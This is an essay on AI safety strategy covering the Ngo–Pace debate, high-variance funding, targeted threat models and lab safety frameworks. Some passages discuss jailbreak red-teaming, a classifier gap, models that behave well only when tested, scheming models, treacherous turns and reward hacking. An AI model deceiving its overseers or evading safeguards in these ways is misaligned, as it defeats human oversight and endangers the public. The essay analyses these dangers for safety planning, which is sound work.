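In 2018 Ben Pace, who helped to run the online forum LessWrong, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, publicly debated in Berkeley whether people who worry about AI should go into AI policy. Ngo argued in favour and Pace against. They didn't find the source of their disagreement that day but kept talking, and in November Ngo set out both positions in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (Ngo, 2018). Pace endorsed the wording of the main disagreements as broadly accurate. He had spent only 20 or 30 hours thinking about policy as a career, and Ngo warned that he had given his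 own side many more words.

Pace's first claim is that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so a few groups now account for a very large share of the total. He pointed to internet companies that grow enormous within a few years, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, in which two donors had given more money than everyone else combined.

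Pace concluded that people should put serious effort into finding high-variance strategies, because human intuitions are too averse to risk and too insensitive to scale. His third claim is that AI policy is a bad place to look for them. Governments are usually too slow and conventional to benefit from a weird idea, and someone who spends years working up to an important post will learn to think about the next election. He counted it against a master's degree in public policy that it is so obviously sensible, because a choice that looks safe to everybody can't be a sign that the person making it will do a million times more than the median.

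### How a heavy tail changes the average

Imagine 1,000 projects that cost the same. Nine hundred achieve nothing, 90 achieve 1 unit of good each, nine achieve 10 each, and one achieves 1,000. The total is 1,180, and the best project supplies 85 per cent of it. By contrast, the tallest of 1,000 adults supplies only a little over a thousandth of their combined height.

The average project achieves 1.18, which beats a safe alternative that always achieves 1. But a funder who picks 20 of the projects at random has a 98 per cent chance of missing the big success. Her projects will then average only about 0.18, and she will look like a worse funder than a colleague who played safe. Pace's complaint about risk aversion makes sense here, because almost everyone who tries the better strategy on a small scale will see it fail.

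Pace thought high-variance strategies are a good idea only if the long tail is on the good side, and he believed it was. In his view, most projects "just do nothing", while a few solve open problems or make it easier for people to coordinate. The 1,000 imaginary projects meet this condition because none of them does harm.

### Ngo's replies

Ngo agreed that success had become more heavy-tailed but thought that impact often had not, because someone else would have achieved much the same thing. Without Facebook, MySpace would have become the leading social network, and without Newton, we would still have calculus from Leibniz, who invented it independently. If another group would soon have achieved 950 of the best project's 1,000 units anyway, that project adds only 50. The average across the 1,000 projects then falls to 0.23, and the safe alternative is about four times better.

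One commenter thought this was less true of companies than of scientific discoveries. A website that happens to attract one kind of audience early on may come to depend on that audience, and once a billion people use a site, a rival with a better design can't easily replace it. That is plausible, but the commenter admitted to having few good examples.

Ngo also distinguished high-impact goals from high-variance strategies. A start-up with a crazy idea should probably still raise money in the ordinary way and follow the standard advice. He thought that reducing the risk of extinction was also a crazy idea, and that people could pursue it by the means that had worked for other movements, such as good research, money, public support and political influence.

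The last of these was his main reason for favouring policy. Governments can coerce people and act on a huge scale, and he credited them with driving the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet. Influencing them may be hard, but so is producing any other very large success. He also borrowed an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real change comes only in a crisis and depends on which ideas are "lying around" at the time. Ngo expected AI systems less general than humans to cause a political shock within a few decades, perhaps through unemployment or "something even less predictable". He thought governments would then panic and listen to whichever advisers were available. Ngo was replying to an argument for high variance, but his own argument supports general preparedness, and it works only if the first great shock leaves time to act on the advice.

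Ngo and Pace also disagreed about what AI safety lacked. Ngo thought people would probably find a technical solution, but that the chance of getting the careful oversight most solutions required might be only 50 per cent. Pace thought a solution improbable, but expected people to implement it well if they found one. To illustrate, we can give Ngo an 80 per cent chance of a solution and a 50 per cent chance that it is implemented well, give Pace 10 and 90, and multiply each pair to get the chance of success. On Ngo's figures, making good implementation 10 percentage points likelier adds 8 points to the chance of success, while making a solution 10 points likelier adds 5. On Pace's figures, the same changes add 1 point and 9 points. So the two could have agreed completely about heavy tails and still chosen different careers.

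### When small groups do harm

One commenter rejected Pace's belief that most failures have no effect, saying that small groups of passionate people had often changed the world for the worse. The commenter suggested that without the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the First World War might not have happened or might have taken another form. Ngo agreed that there were long tails on the bad side, and gave as examples revolutions, environmental groups that blocked genetically engineered crops, and "perhaps also OpenAI". He was less sure that small groups had often created dangerous technologies that nobody else would have made.

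Very few disasters would reverse the comparison. If one of the 900 projects that achieved nothing had instead done 1,000 units of harm, the average would drop from 1.18 to 0.18. With successes of that size happening once in 1,000 projects, the risky projects would stay ahead of the safe alternative only if equally large disasters happened less than once in about 5,500. Nobody has a record of AI projects good enough to distinguish those rates. Pace's condition is therefore a judgement about which projects people will try. It is easy to accept for small research grants but much harder for founding an AI company.

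### If nobody can name the solution

Pace's argument for high-variance strategies, as Ngo recorded it, starts from heavy tails. Pace also doubts that anyone will find a technical solution, which suggests a second argument, based on the possibility that nobody has thought of the right hypothesis yet. If no existing research programme contains the answer, putting more money into the best of them may do very little. A funder can't choose an idea that nobody has had, but she can choose people who tend to have ideas that others don't, and give each enough money to pursue one for a year or two. If one succeeds, everyone else can adopt the result.

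The case for funding unusual people holds only if they have a better chance per dollar of finding the missing idea than the next person an established programme would hire. The failure of the known programmes doesn't show this by itself. Most unusual ideas are unusual because they're wrong, and the missing one might come from an ordinary researcher who adds one step to an established programme. The condition is more likely to hold when thousands of researchers have already explored the same ideas.

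Even then, the argument supports variety, which is different from a wide spread of outcomes. A funder who backs one project drawn at random from the harmless 1,000 faces a standard deviation of about 32 units. If she backs 1,000 independent projects with those odds, each is still a long shot, but the standard deviation of their average outcome is only about 1.

Diversification doesn't help with disasters that affect everybody. If each project has a 1 in 5,500 chance of causing one, a funder who backs 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 6 chance of causing at least one. Supporters of high variance sometimes argue instead that we need to reach some minimum level of safety, and this argument does favour a wide spread of outcomes for its own sake.

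### Research as a product of many factors

There is some evidence for heavy tails in science itself. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) studied how many papers people in research laboratories published, and reported that some scientists produced new work at least fifty times faster than others. Zener (1968) noted that more than a third of the staff produced nothing by this measure.

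Shockley's explanation was that output is the product of several nearly independent factors. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, be able to solve it, recognise the result and finish writing it up. If any factor is zero, so is the output. A scientist who is 50 per cent better than a colleague on each of eight factors will produce about 26 times as much.

Zener assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. If the factors are also independent, the most productive tenth of researchers produce 19 per cent of all output with one factor, 46 per cent with four and 71 per cent with eight. These distributions don't have heavy tails, because the maximum on each factor limits total output, to 256 times the average in the case of eight factors. But the product of many independent factors is often close to a log-normal distribution,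 in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, and that distribution does have a heavy tail. Gwern, in *Leaky Pipelines*, adds that people often suggest power laws, which have even heavier tails, for data of this kind, but that a log-normal sometimes fits better.

If this is how research works, a funder shouldn't pick people for brilliance alone. A brilliant mathematician with no free time will produce nothing, and a modest grant that frees her for a year could be worth far more than the same grant to someone who already has time. This seems the best practical advice in the argument, though it favours people who are good at everything as much as eccentrics.

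The counts themselves are weaker evidence about impact. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) warns that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability isn't, because scientists may cite whichever paper already has the most citations. Paper counts also can't be negative, so Shockley's model can't represent a scientist whose work makes the world worse, which is the possibility Pace's critics had in mind.

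### Making people who could have the idea

A more drastic proposal is to create people who are much better at having ideas. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he wasn't smart enough to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and he doesn't think anyone else is. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advance human genetic engineering, according to the podcast description for Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025).

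Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that "we don't have the right ideas" for building safe AGI, for stopping its development, or for persuading everyone to leave it alone for a century. He thinks good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than cutting into one. People who want to build AGI can also learn from each failed attempt, whereas people who want it to be safe may get only one try and so must rely more on thinking. He infers that extra intelligence would help the people who want safe AGI more.

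His surgical example is also a problem for Pace. If large good effects require much more understanding than large bad ones, people who try bold things without understanding them should cause more disasters than triumphs.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level he puts at about one person in a trillion. He favours making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many of the variants associated with high IQ. He thinks scientists already know enough about which variants to choose. The main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to get such a cell into the chemical state from which a healthy child can develop.

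The proposal has features of both general preparedness and high-variance strategies. It doesn't specify the missing idea, and very capable people might help with any problem held back by a lack of insight, much as Bostrom hoped well-informed people would. But it is also a long shot. Nobody can predict its results, and society couldn't easily reverse it.

Time is the most obvious difficulty. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ* concedes that the method is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, because the children have to grow up. He replies that speeding it up still has value if AGI might come late. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, then saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 cuts the risk by

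$$0.95^{40}-0.95^{50}\approx 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance each year, the gain is about 1 point. The same calculation with a 20 per cent chance gives about a hundredth of a point, so the case depends heavily on not expecting AGI soon. All these figures also assume that the enhanced people would certainly succeed.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky support the idea, provided governments first shut down the development of more powerful AI. They don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against AI companies. They want these researchers to have years or decades, and they recommend investing in several other approaches.

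Benson-Tilsen gives many of the objections himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), though he doesn't believe all of them. Enhanced people might work on building AGI, which pays well and offers plenty of experiments. Many researchers can work on that problem in parallel, and one new method often leads to others. Progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, depends more on patience and on understanding earlier failures, so it might gain less from the same increase in intelligence. One commenter pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. This suggests that intelligence alone doesn't lead people to the problem, though people far above that level might act differently.

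### Ngo's later bets

Ngo has since moved towards Pace's view. In 2018 he compared successful people to famous investors who made billions from one good insight, and thought their success was little evidence that they could do exceptional things in general. In a comment on *My 2025 donations (so far)*, he wrote that he "used to not actually believe in heavy-tailed impact", and had thought on some level that people such as Elon Musk kept getting lucky. He now thinks that people can be "good not just lucky", and wants to direct outreach at the very best thinkers instead of recruiting widely.

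The post lists about $460,000 of donations, of which $360,000 was his own money. He says he used his research taste in giving $200,000 of this to a research group on complex systems, to Janus, whom he calls the Jane Goodall of AI, and to Sahil, a researcher whose plans he found ambitious but wasn't sure would work. He funded two other projects because he thought the community as a whole should fund them. He would now give perhaps half as much to one of them, Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and nothing to the other, a public debate in London that cost him about $25,000. He also says he was uninterested in almost all the AI governance work that others were funding.

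He reasons that he controls a very small share of the money in AI safety and holds unusual views that he has spent a long time developing, so he can add most by funding what others would miss. He has decided that hiring research assistants for himself may be the most effective way to bet on his taste. Funding what others would miss partly answers his old point about replacement, since nobody else is likely to make the same grants, but it doesn't show that his taste is good. He chose people with whom he has productive conversations, and they may share his blind spots.

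### Cheap failures and recognisable winners

A trained emergency team can be useful even if nobody can pick the one good idea out of a thousand, but high-variance funding can't, because nearly every attempt is expected to fail and a rare success has to make up for the rest. The failures also have to be cheap, as Ngo's mostly are. For example, Ngo loses $100,000 if Sahil's research comes to nothing.

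People also have to recognise the success. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that they can, at least in alignment. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were reliably fooled about whether they knew how to make gold. Suppose 1,000 small grants each produce a theory, only one theory is correct, and there is enough money to develop ten further. A funder who can't tell the theories apart has a 1 in 100 chance of including the correct one among the ten.

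She may also choose a wrong theory and believe it. If no one acts on the theory, the most that is lost is the grant. But if an AI company trusts it and builds a very powerful system that turns out to be unsafe, the harm goes beyond the lost grant.

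## The case for targeted work on a named threat

A funder who backs 1,000 strange ideas has to recognise the one that works, which is much easier if she can say beforehand which threat it must counter. People who favour targeted bets can admit that the list of dangers is incomplete, but they think the next dollar is usually still best spent on a listed danger.

### Finding out whether a measure works

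Suppose an AI company fears that a novice could use its model to make a biological weapon. It can pay experts to try to get the model to help them make one, see how far they get, fix the weaknesses and let them try again. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this procedure. If the company's own testers can't succeed at a safe stand-in task, an attacker probably can't cause real harm either. But an attacker may try much harder, so the paper recommends giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

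In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set itself a deadline for developing an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) on questions about chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find such flaws, combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, nearly three months early. It is hard to imagine a comparable target for general preparedness.

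Testing helps a lot when most ideas fail. Suppose a team has ten possible defences, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. If it has to pick one without testing, it has a 20 per cent chance of success. A perfect test raises that to $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent, because the team then fails only if all ten are useless. If the test also passes one useless defence in ten, the figure drops to about 69 per cent, and if it passes half of them, to about 33 per cent. A test could easily be that unreliable if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

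Feedback can also come late or be inconclusive, even when a threat has been named. *Reading It For The Cybers*, a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, which Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic took a worse view of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In that case, there was at least a standard that the filters could fail to meet. For automated AI research, the same commentary notes, models now do so well on the best task-based tests that the results are no longer very informative. Anthropic (2026) had conceded in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for such research, and that doing so took more subjective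 judgement than it would like.

People can test general measures too. A company can time a shutdown of every copy of its model to check whether the shutdown mechanism works. But testing whether staff would decide to use it requires a drill, and whoever writes the drill has to choose a specific threat.

### Different threats need different remedies

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that people use "AI misuse" for two very different threats. One is that AI lets a weak group, such as a terrorist cell, do far more damage than defenders can prevent. The other is that people who already have power, such as the head of an AI company or a government, use AI to make their position impossible to challenge.

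A company can hinder terrorists by training its model to refuse their requests or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Neither measure does much to stop a chief executive who can order staff to supply a version that refuses nothing. Better computer security keeps out thieves, but the executive already has authorized access. Shlegeris worries that AI companies will make progress against terrorists, describe this as solving misuse, and neglect the threat he thinks is worse.

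One reply was that refusals still help a little. If the ordinary model reliably refuses to help with a coup, the executive has to ask for an unrestricted one, and the company can require several people to approve that. This seems right, but much of the protection comes from the approval rule, which nobody would have written without thinking about the executive. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends internal controls that would restrict even the chief executive's ability to get round the rules on use. However, this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

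The same problem arises with "loss of control", which Shah and colleagues divide by remedy. They would treat somebody deliberately setting an AI system loose much like terrorism, by restricting access. They would rely on better training and monitoring to address a system escaping against its makers' wishes. They expect to need a specific remedy for people gradually handing over so many decisions that they can't take them back. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, draws a simpler contrast in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He ties misuse to the safeguards that developers build and test, and loss of control to how carefully they train a model and how well they can look inside it.

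A specific threat model can show that a popular measure would be of little use. Many researchers want better ways to detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people overseeing it. Shlegeris thinks they underrate the possibility that early powerful models will scheme quite obviously, and that companies will use them anyway because of competition. Better detection would then add little, but better ways to limit what a known schemer can do would be valuable. He also expects most of the risk from the first such models to come from companies using them to develop more AI, since that work gives the models access to computing power and model weights. If he is right, a small safety team could concentrate on limiting what known schemers can do during AI development.

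This argument is strongest against general technical fixes. Preparation for noticing a danger and deciding what to do about it may survive the objection.

### Planning with an imperfect rulebook

In an online argument, a sceptic doubted that anyone could tell whether such work helped. An AI safety researcher replied by imagining two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game. One team spends an hour studying the rulebook, while the other throws its copy away and watches television. Neither has had any feedback, and the studious team's ideas may be bad, but the researcher would still bet on that team.

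The researcher's real examples were small and specific, such as what would happen if a programmer typed a minus sign instead of a plus. Someone at OpenAI once made a mistake of this kind, and a language model in training learned to write the sort of text that people had rated worst. Thinking about such errors in advance seems better than waiting for one.

The board-game example assumes that the team has the right rulebook for the game it will play. Suppose that studying the right rulebook raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, while studying the wrong one lowers it to 45. Studying then beats watching television if the rulebook has more than a 20 per cent chance of being the right one. But a third team might spend the hour practising how to make decisions together, and raise its chance to 55 per cent in any game. Studying beats that only if the rulebook has more than a 40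 per cent chance of being the right one. The example is therefore a strong argument against the view that planning is pointless, but it supports targeted work over general preparedness only if the named threat is fairly likely to be the real one.

### The cost of broad measures

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, wants safety restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) imagines several ways AI could have gone very badly and points out that a measure against one can make another worse. Keeping the best models from the public makes it harder for criminals to use them. It also makes it easier for a few people with access to dominate everybody else, and harder for journalists and courts to keep watch on a government that uses AI.

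In one of his scenarios, a broad measure helps cause the disaster. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and bars all new models from general release. The best systems are then used only inside the laboratories and for national security. Rumours spread about what they can do, China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

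Broad measures also have more ordinary drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. In November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause delays the harmless uses of a model along with the dangerous ones. If a company kept using its newest models internally during a pause, Barak's worry that failures in closed environments are more likely to stay hidden would also apply.

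But a measure aimed at one threat can still have broad effects. A government could shut down every public model to stop one kind of bioweapon, whereas a law that protects whistleblowers might help against dozens of threats and inconvenience hardly anyone. Barak's argument supports measures with few side effects, and some of those are general. He himself recommends work on alignment and oversight because it would help in most of his scenarios.

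The cost argument also doesn't settle how much risk to take. A targeted bet can be cautious, as when a company filters questions about virology, or reckless, as when a government stakes everything on beating one rival to superintelligence.

### Threat models and "robustly good" research

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about how much to rely on a particular story of disaster. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished survey he now marks as "extremely out of date", Nanda sorted their work by the reasons they gave for it. He found five approaches: addressing threat models, developing plans to build safe AGI, doing "robustly good" research, clearing up confused concepts, and recruiting more researchers.

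He focused on three threat models. In a "treacherous turn", an AI system with the wrong goals behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. In "you get what you measure", people give powerful systems goals that are easy to score, such as raising a country's economic output, and come to depend on the systems before they can correct for what the score leaves out. In the third, many groups have AGI and existing institutions can't get them to cooperate. The three lead to different work. For example, a researcher worried about a treacherous turn might study how training could give a system a goal that matches the intended one only on the training data.

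Nanda classed interpretability, forecasting and robustness as "robustly good" approaches. Interpretability tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network, and robustness research studies how to stop systems failing on unfamiliar data. Researchers justify this work with many rough arguments for the same conclusion, so the case for it doesn't depend on any single premise, but it is harder to tell whether the reasoning is good. Nanda warned that a "robustly good" project could still do more harm than good, and disclosed that he had recently started working on interpretability.

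The two approaches overlap somewhat. Nanda's reasons for interpretability include catching a treacherous turn before anyone releases the system, and he later described the approaches as ends of a spectrum. He also defended starting from a specific story, even a flawed one, because research on a vague problem tends to lose focus. Work that helps in many of the scenarios on a list may not help in one that was left out. The closest thing to general preparedness in his survey is recruitment, which he thought especially valuable if people will understand what needs doing only in the last few years before AGI.

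### What DeepMind addressed and what it left for later

Shah and colleagues show how a laboratory makes such a choice in practice. They first divide severe harm into four sources by the remedy each needs, and don't claim that the list is complete. In misuse, a person tells the AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does what its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't realise that its action is harmful. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

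They address misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already works well against them. They leave out structural risks because these often need separate remedies, including new norms and institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply.

They then sort dangers by how foreseeable the required AI abilities are. For severe harm, they don't think it is acceptable to wait for an accident and learn from it. But precautions against poorly understood abilities may be useless or harmful, so they postpone work on dangers that depend on abilities not yet in sight. These include AI systems that edit their own weights, systems whose goals drift as they learn new concepts while working, and whatever new abilities a superintelligence might have. They expect to see these dangers coming in time, provided that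 safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research.

This depends on an assumption they call approximate continuity, that AI's abilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Under this assumption, progress could still be very fast in calendar time. They accept that if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human economic work, a major problem would very probably have gone unforeseen.

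Even if a model's abilities grow smoothly, the danger it poses may rise suddenly. Suppose an attack requires a model to complete 20 steps. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack works about once in 90 tries. At 95 per cent per step, it works more than once in three. People tracking that attack would see the change coming, but people who had never thought of it would see only a model getting somewhat better at 20 ordinary tasks. Smooth progress therefore gives more protection against dangers that people have identified but put off working on than against dangers nobody has identified.

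### Safety frameworks as lists

The leading laboratories have written similar choices into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

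Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a risk report that covers these threat models "at a minimum" and explains how it decided which risks to assess. This requirement leaves room for an unlisted danger but sets no method for finding one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight claims in its case about misalignment, so the company at least treats sufficiency as something it has to argue for. But that claim is part of the misalignment analysis and doesn't establish that the four thresholds cover every serious danger.

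OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires stronger safeguards. The original framework of December 2023 also promised a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", while the 2025 revision describes a general review of risks that can add a category. OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for much the same dangers, and also for harmful manipulation.

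The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has the most explicit procedure for unlisted dangers. It names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also draw up their own list of other possible risks, starting from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights and using what they know about accidents and near misses. Their testing must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. This procedure still depends on somebody recognising a danger, but it makes signatories responsible for looking.

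Laboratories also use measures that don't depend much on the list of named threats. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in closed environments during research, watching how they behave, and responding to incidents. A closed environment might keep a danger from spreading even if nobody had named it. So a company can organise its promises around a few threats and still do a fair amount of general preparation.

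### When the list follows what is easy to measure

A list of named threats can draw money and attention to whatever is easiest to name. OpenAI's 2025 criteria for tracking a category include whether it can be measured. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, but the company currently tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Its other, better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

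A laboratory that counted only visible progress could choose the wrong threat to work on. Suppose one threat makes up 10 per cent of the total risk and a year's work would halve it, while another makes up 40 per cent and the same work would reduce it by 15 per cent. Work on the first would remove 5 per cent of the total risk, and work on the second would remove 6 per cent.

In his essay, Barak favors restrictions aimed at measurable risks, but he guesses that if AI does turn out badly, it will be through a "hot mess", his catch-all term for disasters with no single cause. These positions are partly compatible, because many parts of a hot mess are smaller versions of listed dangers, such as a limited terrorist attack, and targeted work could remove some of them. But no test of a single model would show how these dangers combine.

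Defenders of lists reply that people can revise them, and Anthropic has done so. According to its change log, the company added a threshold for state weapons programmes in March 2025, split its threshold for automated research in two, and later redefined the one for new biological weapons. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended its safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. These changes are useful, but they mostly divide or extend dangers already on the list, which Steele and Stefánsson would call refinement. Even the separate threshold for misalignment concerns a danger people had discussed for decades. The revisions therefore give little evidence that companies can discover a new kind of danger in time.

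The other reply is that work on the wrong target can still produce useful tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* sets out more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' reasoning as responses to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs of Astra's abilities. Both measures might also help against quite different misbehaviour. These by-products reduce the work wasted if the target is wrong, but people who choose a target for its by-products have largely accepted the case for general preparedness.

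### How much of the risk a named threat must carry

Let $s$ be the named threat's share of total risk, and $r$ the fraction of that threat which a budget of targeted work would remove. Let $g$ be the fraction of all risk that the same budget would remove if people spent it on general preparedness. Targeted work removes $rs$ of the total, so it is the better choice when

$$s > \frac{g}{r}.$$

In the earlier calculation with unlisted risk, $r$ was 30 per cent, and $g$ was 7.5 per cent if half the risk was unlisted. The named threat then has to make up more than a quarter of the total risk. If good feedback raised $r$ to 45 per cent, the threshold would fall to a sixth.

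By-products and side effects can be included by letting $b$ be the fraction of all other risk that targeted work removes, which is negative if the work makes other dangers worse. The condition becomes

$$s > \frac{g-b}{r-b}.$$

With $r$ back at 30 per cent, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to about 20 per cent if the targeted work also removes 2 per cent of the other risk. It rises to about 30 per cent if the work's side effects increase the other risk by 2 per cent.

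These figures are hard to reach if the listed risk is spread over many threats. Nanda mentions a survey in which AI researchers, on average, rated five threat models about equally plausible. If five threats shared the listed half of the risk equally, each would carry 10 per cent of the total. Without by-products, targeted work on one threat would have to remove more than three quarters of that threat's risk to beat general preparedness. The case for a targeted bet is much stronger when one threat carries far more of the risk than the others.

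Anthropic's published ratings, such as "low" and "very low", aren't enough to estimate $s$. They describe the risk that remains from each threat after the company's precautions, but calculating a share also requires an estimate of the risk from everything that isn't on the list.

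## The case for finding better concepts first

Anyone who estimates a threat's share of the total risk also assumes that the threat is clearly defined. Suppose a president asks an AI system to keep him in office, and the system, which has its own reasons for wanting him there, proposes most of the plan. The estimator has to count this either as a human seizing power or as an AI seizing power. If most of the likely futures are mixed in this way, neither share is very informative.

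Richard Ngo, who debated AI policy with Ben Pace in 2018, now thinks that much of AI strategy has this problem. In his view, people should look for better concepts that could supply the missing hypotheses, as well as preparing for the possibility that some are missing. Like Pace's strategies, this search is a long shot, but if it succeeded, people could make better targeted bets or prepare more sensibly.

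### Thin concepts

Around the end of 2025, Ngo argued about this online with an AI strategy researcher. The researcher had listed important ideas that, in their view, didn't introduce big new concepts. The list included the original case that AI might take over, the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and warnings that people might use AI to seize power.

Ngo replied that the takeover case was by far the most influential of these and had introduced plenty of new concepts. They included instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources, and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. The simulation argument would be momentous if true but has had very little effect. Ngo thinks this is partly because it gives people almost no new concepts for thinking about whatever is outside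 the simulation.

Ngo placed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, somewhere in between. He called its concepts "thin", partly because it is unclear whether they are well defined. Even "extinction" has awkward cases, such as a world where everyone has been uploaded to computers or lies frozen awaiting revival. "Lock-in", in which some set of values permanently controls the future, is harder still to define, and Ngo thinks the outcome will probably be a borderline case. For example, a world government might have AI judges who enforce a constitution that nine tenths of the citizens can vote to amend. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether its values were locked in.

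A concept can also be well defined but useless. Personality tests score people on many axes, most of which have little connection to anything else known about how people think. Ngo views Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" similarly. He would probably object to a report that found conflicting definitions of "loss of control" and responded by sorting cases into three degrees. The report separates the mildest degree from the others partly by an economic threshold that US agencies use for national emergencies. The threshold is arbitrary, but it could still help two regulators describe the same accident in the same way.

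Ngo wants people to do the kind of work that produced probability theory and the theory of computation. In *ricraz's Shortform*, a page of notes under his username, he gives a smaller example of his own, about the distinction between terminal goals, which an agent values for themselves, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change in plants because they came early and many later genes depend on them. Someone could call these genes terminal and correctly predict that other genes will evolve to help pass them on, even though evolution isn't aiming at chlorophyll.

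Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. If so, gathering resources also shapes what an agent wants, so it is a mistake to imagine one that first gathers resources and later spends them on what it wanted all along. That would change what people should worry about with lock-in. One reader objected that every gene is its own payload, so the analogy gets evolution wrong. Ngo also admits that he can't formally explain how an agent should choose between its goals without calling some of them terminal.

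### Whether people need new concepts to see a danger

The strategy researcher explains AI takeover to acquaintances in ordinary words: AI will be much smarter than humans and will want different things, so it will want to take power from us. The researcher accepted that technical work on the problem needs more specialized concepts. One example is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. This concept helps people see why the danger might arise. So people might identify a risk with the concepts they already have and need new ones only to solve it.

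The researcher also complained that Ngo tends to assume "all the action is in the edge cases" without arguing for it. In most traditional stories about AI takeover, everyone literally dies, so the question of whether frozen people count doesn't arise. It also seems quite possible that alignment will be easy and humans alone will drive a power grab, or that an AI system will seize power from developers who never tried to seize it themselves. The difference between these two scenarios matters because some safeguards work against only one of them, as Shlegeris argued about misuse.

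Ngo answered that he had meant only that the edge cases of extinction might matter, and conceded that he hadn't fully argued his claim about power grabs. To do that, he would need to develop his own theory of them, which "might take a while". The researcher's argument is stronger on this point. A blurred boundary does little harm if most cases are far from it, and Ngo hasn't yet shown that most power grabs would be close to it.

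They also disagreed about what counts as a new concept. The researcher pointed out that many of the ideas Ngo credited to longtermism can each be stated in one ordinary sentence. Ngo replied that the same is true of evolutionary fitness and Galileo's laws of motion, and that what matters is whether a set of concepts fits together well enough to produce good explanations and predictions. This standard is reasonable, but it makes his historical claim hard to test. If an idea counts as conceptual progress because it proved fruitful, the record will naturally show that fruitful work involves conceptual progress.

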